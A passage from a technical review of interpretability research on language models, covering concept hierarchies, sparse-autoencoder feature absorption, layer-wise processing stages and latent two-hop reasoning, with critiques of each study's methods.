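Edits have similar effects on concepts that are merely associated. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built directions for 32 pairs of opposites, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. They moved words along one direction and asked the model to rate them on the others. Making "piano" more beautiful, for instance, also made the model more likely to call it soft. The size of these side effects tracked the cosine similarity between the two directions. If the direction from Japan to France overlaps with the one from Asia to Europe, moving Tokyo from Japan to France would also shift its continent toward Europe.

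This overlap would itself be evidence of nested geometry, since the vector for France would contain part of the vector for Europe. But it could also come from ordinary association, because texts about France often mention Europe. Cyprus could help distinguish these explanations, because the United Nations scheme used for these places puts it in Western Asia, but many texts associate it with Europe. If moving Tokyo to Cyprus changed its continent to Europe, association would be the better explanation.

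The edit test gives some evidence that categories nest, but not that a model reaches the continent by way of the country. A model could still do so in an ordinary run. According to the paper, its results don't establish stepwise propagation.

### Sparse autoencoders

LHE requires someone to supply the hierarchy in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for features in the activations themselves. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h in two steps:

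f = ReLU(E h + e)

ĥ = D f + d

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in h. The matrix E determines when a feature is active. Each column of D is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants e and d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

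The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. The columns of D typically have length 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the activity penalty by making D larger and f smaller. Some versions replace the second term with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

This objective rewards short descriptions, which may not match how a model organises its concepts. A small autoencoder might have a single feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for poodles, terriers and beagles. Researchers call this feature splitting. Arranging autoencoders by size gives something like a hierarchy of features, but the number of levels depends on which sizes the researchers chose to train.

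### How a parent feature disappears

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that the sparsity penalty can also hide part of a parent concept. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) for every animal and a further (0, 1) for dogs. A cat is then (1, 0) and a dog is (1, 1). An autoencoder with two features can represent both exactly in either of these ways:

| | Faithful solution | Absorbing solution |
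|---|---|---|
| Vector of the "animal" feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector of the "dog" feature | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active for a cat | animal 1 | animal 1 |
| Active for a dog | animal 1, dog 1 | dog 1.41 |
| Total activity for a dog | 2 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the absorbing one has a lower penalty. Its "animal" feature is active for cats and other animals but not for dogs, because the "dog" feature has absorbed the animal component. Someone who looked only at when the features are active could conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals, although the model adds the animal vector for every dog.

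Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the first absorbed the second.

The same process can suggest a hierarchy of categories where there is none. It requires only that one feature never occurs without the other, and the word "dog" always starts with D. An autoencoder can therefore treat "starts with D" as a parent of "dog", just as it can treat "animal" as one. The pattern indicates that two features occur together, which is a much weaker relation than one being a kind of the other.

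The experiments on real models used first letters because the right answers are known. One autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B had a feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's vector was about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's vector, so the model was using that absorbed part.

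Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. They did not measure it for parent and child categories such as animals and dogs, so its extent there is unknown. Still, when a feature fails to activate on an example of its concept, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept there.

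### Features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge autoencoder features by whether a language model can describe them. One model writes a description from examples of text where the feature is active, and then it or another model uses the description to recognise further examples. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this test to compare trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions that had random weights.

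In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the trained models had a clearer advantage at the smallest sizes. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This difference suggests that the random models scored well because they still give the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" that is easy to describe.

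The number of different tokens that activate a feature did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for more abstract concepts would, while features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at all depths.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, but a list of well-described features for "dog", "poodle" and "animal" is not enough to show that training organised those concepts into a hierarchy. A feature that responds to many different animal names would be better evidence than one that responds only to the word "animal".

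### An autoencoder with the tree built in

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds a hierarchy into the sparse autoencoder. Each top-level feature has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that feature is active and contributes at most one sub-feature. For a dog, the output would be the "animal" vector plus a vector for what distinguishes dogs from other animals. If "dog" is a sub-feature of "animal", the network can't reduce the number of active features by switching "animal" off and keeping "dog" on. However, a separate top-level "dog" feature could still absorb the animal component.

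On activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, this design gave more accurate reconstructions than a standard autoencoder and showed less absorption on the first-letter task. Its features also differed less between languages. The researchers compared the eight most active features at the end of an English sentence with those at the end of its French translation. On average, 8.4 features appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder. The other five language pairs showed the same pattern.

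The trees are weak evidence about the model, because every sub-feature has a parent regardless of the data. Some sub-features also aren't kinds of their parent concept. For example, a "marriage" feature has sub-features for divorce and engagement, and an "airports" feature has one for the token "airport" itself.

The better reconstruction is more informative because it shows that many activations can be described well as a general part plus a specific correction. But the sub-features also give the network more capacity, which could explain some of the improvement. Training the same design on a model with random weights would show how much depends on what Gemma has learned.

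### More general and more specific words

Researchers can also test autoencoder features for relations between two words. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied four relations between pairs of words from WordNet: synonymy (same meaning), antonymy (opposite meanings), hypernymy (the second word is more general) and hyponymy (the second word is more specific). They placed 1,000 pairs for each relation, and 1,000 unrelated pairs, in neutral sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal". They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to classify the relation.

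The probe did best on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models. At the best layer for each relation, its accuracy was 0.98 for antonymy, 0.84 for hyponymy, 0.75 for hypernymy and 0.74 for synonymy, compared with 0.20 for guessing. The best layer varied by relation and the signal was spread broadly around the middle of the network, so the study found no single layer for relations.

Reversing the two words in a pair turns hypernymy into hyponymy and vice versa. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer for both orders, so it could not be right about both. In a separate test on Llama, accuracy on hypernym pairs fell only from 0.88 to 0.81 after reversal, so the activations must contain information about direction. Accuracy on hyponym pairs fell further, from 0.89 to 0.65. Diera and Scherp take this as a sign that models represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. However,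 the two sets contain different word pairs, so the choice of words may explain part of the difference.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that mattered most to the probe. For each relation in Llama, they added the top 256 features to sentences with unrelated words. In a separate test, they removed these features from sentences with the relation.

| Relation | Switched to the relation after adding features (net) | Lost the relation after removing features | Change in the probe's margin after removal |
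|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 66% | 24% | −0.35 |
| Antonymy | 79% | 62% | −0.49 |
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% | −0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 75% | 41% | −0.94 |

The margin is the probe's score for the correct relation minus its highest score for any other relation, in standardised units. Adding features worked about equally well for the two hierarchical relations. Removing them reduced the margin about five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy, although the share of sentences that lost the relation differed by only 6 percentage points. Diera and Scherp conclude that hypernymy is spread redundantly over many features, while hyponymy depends on a compact set.

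The autoencoder could also produce this pattern. If specific features have absorbed parts of a more general one, removing the general feature leaves those parts in place. The signal would then look redundant even if the model represented it only once.

These effects are all changes in the probe's answers. Diera and Scherp chose the features by their weight in the probe, so changing them was bound to affect its answers more than changing random features. As they acknowledge, the results don't show that the features influence the model's own predictions. Showing that would require making the same edits while the model completes a sentence such as "A beagle is a kind of".

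## Whether successive layers form processing stages

Before neural language models, software for analysing text often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, another used the labels to work out the grammar, and later programs picked out names and matched pronouns such as "she" to the people they referred to. A transformer's layers all have the same design, with no such division built in, but it could develop one in training. If it did, each kind of information would become available at a different depth.

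### The pipeline in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for this order in the 24 layers of BERT-large. They trained probes for eight tasks and summarised each task's depth with two averages.

The first average, the centre of gravity, comes from a probe that reads a weighted sum of the activations from all layers. Training sets the weights s_ℓ, which are positive and add up to 1:

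centre of gravity = Σ ℓ s_ℓ

The second, the expected layer, comes from a series of probes. The first probe reads only the initial word vectors, which count as layer 0, and each further probe can read one more layer. If Δ_ℓ is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Parts of speech came first, followed by grammatical structure, named entity types, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which mentions refer to the same entity). Relations between entities had no clear place in this order, because information about them was spread over nearly all layers.

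The order holds on average over many sentences, but individual sentences often depart from it. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. The label changed to a sports team only after probes of deeper layers had identified Toronto as the one being smoked. In a strict pipeline, the program that labels names would have finished before the one that assigns roles began.

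### What an average can hide

Suppose a network has five layers. A probe scores 50 percent on the initial word vectors and 90 percent with every layer available. Three properties could reach that score in different ways:

| Property | Score with layers up to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Weights of layers 1 to 5 | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present only at layer 3 | 50, 50, 50, 90, 90, 90 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
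| Each layer resolves a few more cases | 50, 58, 66, 74, 82, 90 | 0.2 each | 3 | 3 |
| Fully present from layer 1 onwards | 50, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0.2 each | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, the expected layer is 8 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 40 = 3, and the centre of gravity is 0.2 × 15 = 3. Both averages match those of the first property, which exists at a single layer. The third property is available at every layer, so favouring one layer doesn't help the probe, and equal weights put the property's centre of gravity in the middle too.

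The expected layer also depends on the mix of easy and hard examples. If adding layer 1 gains 30 points on easy names and adding layer 5 gains 10 points on hard ones, the expected layer is (30 × 1 + 10 × 5) / 40 = 2, even though adding layer 2 gains nothing. Entities in BERT resemble this case, since Tenney and colleagues found that layer 1 already resolved many of them. A test set with more ambiguous names would move entities deeper in the order, even with the same model.

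Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined this evidence in *Does BERT rediscover a classical NLP pipeline?* (2022) and concluded that it did not establish a pipeline. They argued that BERT is organised along linguistic lines, but in a more nuanced way than depth alone can explain.

### Two properties in 25 models

BERT is small and old by current standards. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, in up to six languages. They probed for a word's lemma, which is its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The table gives results for linear probes on English, with depth as a percentage of the network. Selectivity is again accuracy on real labels minus accuracy on random ones.

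| Measurement | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, lemma accuracy | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT-base, inflection accuracy | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lemma accuracy | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lemma selectivity | −0.3 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inflection accuracy | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
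| Llama 3.1 8B, inflection selectivity | 4.1 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 47.4 | 49.7 |

Lemmas become much harder to decode in the deeper layers of BERT, but only slightly harder in those of Llama. Inflection can be decoded at every depth, like the third property in the five-layer example, so a single average layer would describe it poorly.

The selectivity figures complicate both results. At the start of Llama, the inflection probe scores 91.2 percent on real labels and 87.1 percent on random ones. The activation identifies the word so well that the probe could memorise that "walked" is a past tense. A quarter of the way through the layers, accuracy on random labels drops to 45.5 percent, while accuracy on inflection rises. The evidence that Llama represents inflection as such is therefore weak before that depth and good from there onwards.

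For lemmas, accuracy is highest in the first layers and selectivity is highest in the middle layers, so the "lemma layer" depends on the measure. Selectivity is less useful here because learning each word's lemma is close to memorising a label per word, which makes the control task resemble the real one.

Li and Subramani describe their results as extending the older view that layers specialise in different kinds of information. They studied only two properties, both of single words, so their results can't show whether semantic roles or coreference appear in later layers in modern models.

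### Specific concepts before general ones

Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, compared the depths of specific and general concepts by patching activations instead of training probes. One of their examples works like this:

1. The source prompt describes a thing and ends with its name: "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric".
2. The target prompt asks about something else: "The color of a cherry is".
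3. At one layer, the activation at "turmeric" replaces the one at "cherry". The effect of the patch is the resulting increase in the score of "yellow".

They repeated this at every layer and kept the five layers with the largest effects. The centre of gravity is the average of these five layer numbers, weighted by a softmax of the effects. For each concept, they averaged the results over its nouns. They then counted how often a child concept had a lower centre of gravity than its parent, in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters:

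| Model | Animals (%) | Food (%) | Trees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62 | 71 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B | 53 | 67 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67 | 73 | 89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 78 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50 | 63 | 69 |

Almeida and colleagues summarise their results by saying that finer concepts come first in about 61 to 78 percent of cases. Of the 18 results, 12 fall within that range. Depending on the statistical test, 14 or 16 of the 18 were significant.

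The tests probably overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat each parent-child pair as a separate observation. The tree category has only six parents, with an average of 7.5 children each. A parent whose centre of gravity happens to be high will come after nearly all of its children, so one unusual parent can add seven or eight successes. This could also explain how the tree category produced both 22 and 89 percent.

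The measure also may not locate concepts. A patch carries over everything that earlier layers have added, so a large effect at layer 8 doesn't mean that layer 8 stores anything. In the turmeric example, the source prompt contains the answer, "yellow", which attention could have copied to the position of "turmeric". The nouns and prompts also differ between concepts, so the result may mean only that patches for "tea" work best at earlier layers than patches for "beverage". Testing whether a model reading "tea" identifies it as tea before classifying it as a beverage would take two measurements on the same word.

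Some fine-before-coarse order would be unsurprising in that case too, because the token "tea" already identifies tea at layer 0, while its category has to come from the model's weights. A description such as "a hot drink made from leaves" might produce the opposite order.

Nava and Wyart's theory, in which broad divisions come before fine ones, is compatible with the patching study because the theory ranks principal components by variance within one set of vectors, while the study ranks layers. Suppose layer 1 adds a component of length 1 that separates dogs from cats, and layer 2 adds a component of length 3 that separates animals from plants. The fine distinction appears at the earlier layer, but after layer 2 the broad distinction accounts for more of the variance and is the first principal component.

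### Decodable, written and needed

An order of depths can refer to at least four things: where a property is first decodable, where it is best decodable, which layer writes it, and which later layers need it. They can all differ for a single property. Imagine a five-layer model that reads a question about Tokyo, with a separate probe at each layer for the country Tokyo is in:

| Layer | What the layer does | Probe accuracy at "Tokyo" afterwards (%) |
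|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a faint country component | 60 |
| 2 | Adds a strong country component | 90 |
| 3 | Copies the country to the end of the question | 90 |
| 4 | Removes the name's spelling, which had interfered with the probe | 98 |
| 5 | Overwrites part of the country component | 80 |

A probe can first decode the country at layer 1 and decodes it best at layer 4, but layer 2 writes most of it and layer 3 depends on it. A researcher who edited "Tokyo" after layer 4, where the probe works best, would find no effect on the answer and might wrongly conclude that the model never used the country.

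Similarly, the maps from child to parent concepts in Llama 3.1 8B decoded the parent well from layer 12, but edits from that layer onwards rarely worked.

The expected layer in the BERT study is roughly the average layer at which examples first become decodable, while Li and Subramani's curves show where a property is most decodable. Neither measurement can show that late layers depend on what early layers produce, which is what would make the layers a pipeline. Testing for that dependence requires intervening on the layers.

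### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Let f(h) be what one layer adds to the activation h, and g what the next layer adds. The final activation is then

normal order: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

first layer of the pair deleted: h + g(h)

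If neither layer responds to what the other has added, then g(h + f(h)) equals g(h), and the swap changes nothing. If the second layer depends on the result of the first, both edits should do damage.

The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy after these deletions and swaps, and models with more layers withstood them better. However, deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia. For the layers in between, swaps did less harm than deletions. This would be expected if neighbouring layers work mostly independently, because a swap loses only their interaction, while a deletion also loses the deleted layer's output, f(h).

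These results rule out a pipeline in which every layer does one indispensable step, but not broad stages. If layers 5 to 10 all join the tokens of names, the order of layers 7 and 8 hardly matters. Lad and colleagues in fact proposed four stages of this kind, based partly on other measurements:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join the tokens of a word or name | Early attention goes mostly to the nearest preceding tokens |
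| Feature engineering | Build up features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next words | Neurons that promote particular words appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85 percent of the way through |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftovers and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress particular words outnumber those that promote them |

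The first stage is consistent with the finding that entities are easiest to tell apart about a fifth of the way through the network. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently. Their accuracy figures are averages over ordinary text, in which many words are easy to predict, so an edit that stopped the model from ever recalling a rare fact might barely lower them.

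### How much of the depth models use

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured what each layer writes separately from what later layers depend on. Most of its experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems.

To measure how much each layer writes to the residual stream, they divided the length of the layer's contribution by the length of the stream. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. They also calculated the cosine between the contribution and the stream. A negative cosine suggests that the layer is erasing something already in the stream, and a positive one suggests that it is strengthening it. Most of the first half leaned towards erasing, and the second half towards strengthening. This measure is rough, because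 a layer that erases one feature and adds another would look like pure erasure.

To measure need, they skipped one layer and recorded how much the contribution of every later layer changed:

relative change = ‖usual contribution − contribution after the skip‖ / ‖usual contribution‖

The researchers took the maximum change in later layers over all tokens and prompts, so that a rare dependence would still count. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers strongly, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. But skipping late layers disturbed the prediction of the next word about as much as skipping early ones. The late layers are therefore needed for the prediction, though other layers make little use of their output.

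In a variant, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top. Information about an entity that later words depend on must therefore come mainly from the first half, which is consistent with the failure of late edits to "Tokyo".

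This experiment is the best evidence here for functional stages, and it supports two broad ones. The first half of the layers gathers information that later layers and later words use, and the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next word. One weakness is that the experiment skips only one layer at a time. If two late layers supply the same information, skipping either one will have little effect, even though later layers need that information.

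If models worked through problems one step per layer, harder problems should also use more of the late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, where e_ℓ is the influence of layer ℓ on later layers at later tokens:

depth score = Σ ℓ e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

In a test with 20 examples per level, the depth score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Like the centre of gravity, the depth score is a weighted average of layers, so it would not change if a harder problem made early and late layers more influential in the same proportion.

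Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one does not. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map from the activations of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each network. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. The matching depths suggest that both models go through similar changes in a similar order. But the maps were not perfect, and the part of the larger model's activations that they failed to predict could reflect computation that the smaller model does not do.

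Transformers do not seem bound to use the same depth for easy and hard problems. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems and found that later steps of a calculation used deeper layers, though they inspected only four examples. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers several times, and in models trained to predict only the answers. On problems longer than those in training, predicting only the answers during training raised accuracy from 41 to 48 percent for the standard transformer and from 36 to 63 percent for the design with reused layers. Ordinary pretraining, which makes a model predict every word of a text, may therefore partly explain why large models show so little sign of using extra depth for harder problems.

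## Intermediate entities in multi-step questions

A transformer chooses each token in a single pass through its layers. If it answers the champagne prompt by finding the country and then its capital, it must finish the first step in an earlier layer than the one where it begins the second. Such questions therefore test whether later layers use results computed in earlier ones.

### Three routes to Paris

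The champagne prompt is a two-hop question, meaning that answering it takes two triples, linked by the intermediate entity France. A model could arrive at Paris in at least three ways:

- By composition, it works out France from "champagne" and then uses France to look up Paris.
- By a memorised shortcut, it links champagne or the whole question directly to Paris, because they occurred together in training text.
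- By parallel association, the alternative that Nanda describes, it adds a general French component to a capital-city component and gets Paris.

| Observation | Composition | Memorised shortcut | Parallel association |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lens shows "France" | expected | not needed | expected |
| Replacing France changes the answer | expected | not expected | expected |
| The model can combine facts that never occurred together | expected | not expected | possible |
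| In some layers, replacing France works but replacing Paris doesn't | expected | not expected | not expected |

Most experiments have tested composition against shortcuts. Only the last row clearly separates it from parallel association.

### Early evidence for each hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 on 45,595 questions such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate entity is Stevie Wonder. They used a separate measure for each hop.

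To test the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and took the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed either the song, for example to "Thriller", or the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of", and counted how often the original wording gave the higher log probability.

For the second hop, they compared the output probabilities P for the two-hop question with the probabilities Q for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

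consistency = −½ H(P, Q) − ½ H(Q, P)

H is the cross-entropy, which is lower when two sets of probabilities agree. Yang and colleagues shifted the activation very slightly in the direction that most increased the first-hop score and counted how often consistency also rose.

| Measure, at the best layer | 7B (%) | 13B (%) | 70B (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song or other subject replaced | 71 | 72 | 78 | 50 |
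| First hop, relation replaced | 63 | 64 | 76 | 50 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 | 50 |

The evidence for the first hop grew with model size, but the evidence for the second did not. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on the same question in up to 46 percent of cases. Yang and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25 percent, but two independent tests with success rates of 71 and 64 percent would both succeed 45 percent of the time. The average is therefore little evidence that the two hops work together, although some types of question did much better.

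The 71 percent also comes from the output of the model's last layer, which later tokens can't attend to, so the model can't use an intermediate entity that appears only there. The second-hop measure might not reflect a lookup, because increasing a general "Stevie Wonder" component could make the model more likely to produce his mother's name by association alone.

### An intermediate entity that arrives too late

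Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to remove shortcuts before looking for the two hops. They kept a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" only if the model did not answer "Yoko Ono" to either of two shortened versions, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". The second version contains both "Imagine" and "spouse", so it should also catch many parallel associations, but neither version can catch a memorised answer to the complete question.

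To find the entities, they inserted activations into a separate prompt that makes the model name and describe what the activation represents. Unlike the logit lens, this method can recover names that span several tokens. The table gives the average layer at which the method first succeeded, for questions that the models answered correctly.

| Model (number of layers) | John Lennon at "Imagine" | John Lennon at the last token | Yoko Ono at the last token |
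|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the intermediate entity appears at the end of its description in a much earlier layer than the answer appears at the end of the question, as composition requires. But at the last token, the answer appears in an earlier layer than the intermediate entity in three models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that this reversal is common and argues against the idea that each hop has its own block of layers. The reversal doesn't rule out composition, because the model could, for instance, look up the spouse at "Imagine" and pass only the result to later tokens. The averages for the two entities also cover different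 sets of questions, because the method recovered each entity in only some cases.

Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail when the intermediate entity appears so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. The timing alone is weak support for this. When a model could recall each fact separately but got the combined question wrong, the intermediate entity appeared later than it did for correctly answered questions in four models and earlier in two.

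The better evidence comes from back-patching, which takes an activation from a later layer, puts it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and runs the model from there, giving it more layers to work with. For up to 66 percent of the questions the model had failed, some back-patch produced the right answer. But a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and a question counted as a success if any one pair worked. Counting how often some pair produces a particular wrong answer, such as another musician's spouse, would show how much of the 66 percent is luck.

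### Facts that never occurred together

Testing models on invented facts rules out memorised shortcuts more reliably than testing them on shortened questions. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained Llama 3 8B and three other models on chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with the two facts in separate documents. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer. The other 243 chains served as the test. The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy was at chance level when they had to answer immediately.

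The model may fail because it stores the first fact in a later layer than the second. If facts were stored in random layers, the order would be wrong for only about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. An extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing Hay at layer 10 didn't help either, because what the model learned on the training questions didn't carry over to new ones.

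Llama 3 8B did better when only one of the two facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught it invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked for attributes of that language, such as its creator. The model knew over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. It can't have memorised these answers, because no text links Nadia to Scala's creator.

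Balesni and colleagues call this unequivocal evidence of two-hop reasoning, but parallel association could also produce it. Training may have given "Nadia" a general Scala component, which would favour everything connected with Scala. This would explain why the model fails on chains of two invented facts, since it has no wider set of associations with Hay. Balesni and colleagues do not explain why the two results differ.

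Association is a much less plausible explanation when the intermediate step is a number. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but nothing else about Tesla suggests radon. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent.

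| Model, answering without written reasoning | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Newer models can thus combine facts they are unlikely to have seen together. The figures for Gemini are slightly less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt marked every response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

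The scores for Gemini and Opus were measured with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without these numbers, Gemini's two-hop score was 46 percent. The extra tokens give the model more positions to compute at but no more layers, so a shortage of layers can't be the only reason models fail.

Accuracy doesn't show where a model represents the intermediate step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for the intermediate entity in a model trained on two-hop questions. Under the logit lens, that entity had a high probability by layer 5, which the paper identifies as the transition between the hops. A model can therefore learn to do the hops in order, but a result from a specially trained model is only weak evidence about ordinary ones.

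### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a two-hop answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". Their method produces an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to which others:

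1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. It approximates their output with 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run the substitute on the prompt, with the attention weights fixed at the values from the original model. Add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
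4. Delete the features and links that matter little, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut in which "Dallas" features promote "say Austin" features without going through "Texas".

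The graph describes the substitute, so they tested it by editing features in Haiku itself:

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, while "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model names something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

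The "California" features came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The answer "Sacramento" shows that the shortcut wasn't strong enough to keep Austin as the top answer once the "Texas" features were suppressed. It doesn't show how much each path contributes in an ordinary run, because suppression pushed the features to a negative multiple of their usual value, a larger change than switching them off.

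The method also gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, so the Dallas example shows what can happen inside Haiku, but not what usually happens. And the swap can't rule out parallel association, in which two groups of features both promote "Austin", one adding a Texan component and the other a capital-city component.

### Swapping the unspoken step

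In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested intermediate entities on more prompts, using vectors from the J-lens, which measures how an activation affects the words a model is disposed to say. To exchange a source concept s for a target concept t, they first found the amounts c_s and c_t of the vectors v_s and v_t that best fit the activation. They then swapped the two amounts, which is the same as

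h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each target at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The answer that fitted the new intermediate came first in 54 percent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Memorised shortcuts alone can't explain these successes, because the new answer usually has nothing to do with the words in the prompt.

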